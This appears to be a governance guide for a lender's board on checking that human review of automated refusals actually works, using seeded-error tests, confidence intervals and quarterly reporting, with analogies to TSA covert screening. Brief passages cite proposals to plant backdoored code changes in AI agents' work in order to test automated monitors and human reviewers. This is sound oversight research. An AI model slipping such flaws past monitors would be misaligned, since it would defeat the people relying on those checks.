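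A planted image on a screener's monitor tests only the screener, so TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. GAO reports roughly 6,500 such tests a year. The inspector general's covert tests in September 2015 found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error, according to testimony quoted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. A lender that plants errors only in the reviewers' queue likewise learns nothing about wrong refusals that the software never sends to a reviewer.

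Pistillo and colleagues want AI developers to plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the work of AI agents and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest adding flawed proposals to the decisions that a company reserves for people and reporting the share those people reject. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into records of real agent activity, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

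### Running the test at the lender

Nobody can know whether a particular refused applicant would have repaid, so the lender has to plant mistakes that are clear from the file. It could copy applications it had approved and add a stranger's unpaid debt, or reuse anonymised cases that applicants won on appeal. It should block any letters about these test cases and exclude the cases from its lending figures. It should also agree on the right answers beforehand, because results can depend on who marks the test. More TSA screeners failed their annual skills tests in 2010, after TSA replaced outside assessors with its own staff, who marked less flexibly.

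Each quarter, the lender could add 50 test files, each with a planted error, to about 3,750 real cases. About one file in 76 would then be a test, and the tests would take ten hours of reviewers' time a quarter. Suppose that after a year the reviewers have caught 110 of the 200 errors, or 55%.

Chance affects that result, since a different 200 errors might have been slightly easier or harder. The standard error is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 200, which is about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 62%.

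Under paragraph 7, this is enough to bring the rule back to the board, because the test hasn't ruled out a catch rate below half. If the reviewers' true catch rate is 55%, the lender would need about 380 planted errors before it could expect to rule out a rate below half. It also shouldn't read much into small changes, since chance could easily explain a result of 60% next year. With only 50 errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the directors should look at the total for the past four quarters.

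The interval doesn't account for reviewers behaving differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how many problems people catch in ordinary work. The 55% also covers only errors that reach a reviewer. If the lender planted errors earlier in the process and found that only 60% reached a reviewer, people would catch 33% of all the planted errors.

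A high catch rate can mislead too, because a reviewer who approved every loan would catch every wrong refusal. The lender should therefore also plant correct refusals and count how many reviewers overturn, since the review formula needs both this count and the catch rate.

Directors themselves will never decide enough cases to produce useful statistics. If a board caught three flaws in four planted proposals, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 19% to 99%. A planted flaw in a real merger paper could also do serious damage if nobody found it. Directors could instead hold an exercise once a year, using an old board paper with an error added, and discuss why they did or didn't notice it.

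### What the board should see each quarter

Staff outside the lending department, such as internal auditors, should prepare a short report for the board. For the lender, it would include:

- how many cases fell under the rule, and how many of them a person decided;
- every case in which the software made a reserved decision anyway, with the cause;
- the hours reviewers had, the hours the cases needed, and the number still waiting;
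- the share of cases decided in under two minutes;
- how many overrides and agreements a second person thought were wrong;
- how many people appealed, and how many succeeded;
- errors planted and caught over the past year, with the margin of error;
- emergency exceptions, and changes to the software or its supplier.

A single reserved decision made by the software alone may be an accident, but forty would suggest that the software can refuse applicants whenever someone sets a field wrongly. The lender should then change the software so that it can't send a reserved refusal without a reviewer's decision.

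The report should also show which figures are missing, because a board that sees only the average score could believe that screeners everywhere are taking the test. TSA switched off the projected threats on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software wasn't compatible. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported, and it wasn't analysing the results for national trends. It agreed to GAO's recommendations to collect complete data and analyse them nationally (GAO).

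### Signs that the rule exists only on paper

De Araluce and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which nearly nine in ten executives said their organisations had clear structures, policies and processes for governing AI, but fewer than a quarter of organisations had introduced tools to do it. IBM sells such tools, and a company can supervise AI without them, but the gap is a reason to check practice as well as policy. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

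The clearest sign that the reservation is not holding is a budget with too few hours for the promised reviews. Another is a rise in cases with no rise in staff or backlog, since reviewers must then be spending less time on each case. Directors should also worry if the company keeps renewing an emergency exception, if nobody has run the seeded-error test since the software changed, or if the system prepares the refusal letter before the reviewer opens the file.

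A signature on a procedure is little evidence that the signer can follow it. TSA had screeners sign a statement that they had read changes to their procedures, but officers told GAO that this didn't ensure they knew how to carry them out. A director could learn more by sitting with a reviewer for an hour, which is enough time for five cases at 12 minutes each. The director could ask which refusal the reviewer last overturned, what evidence changed the result and what the manager said about it. If the reviewer can't remember overturning one, the software may be excellent, but the director should ask to see the results of the seeded-error test.
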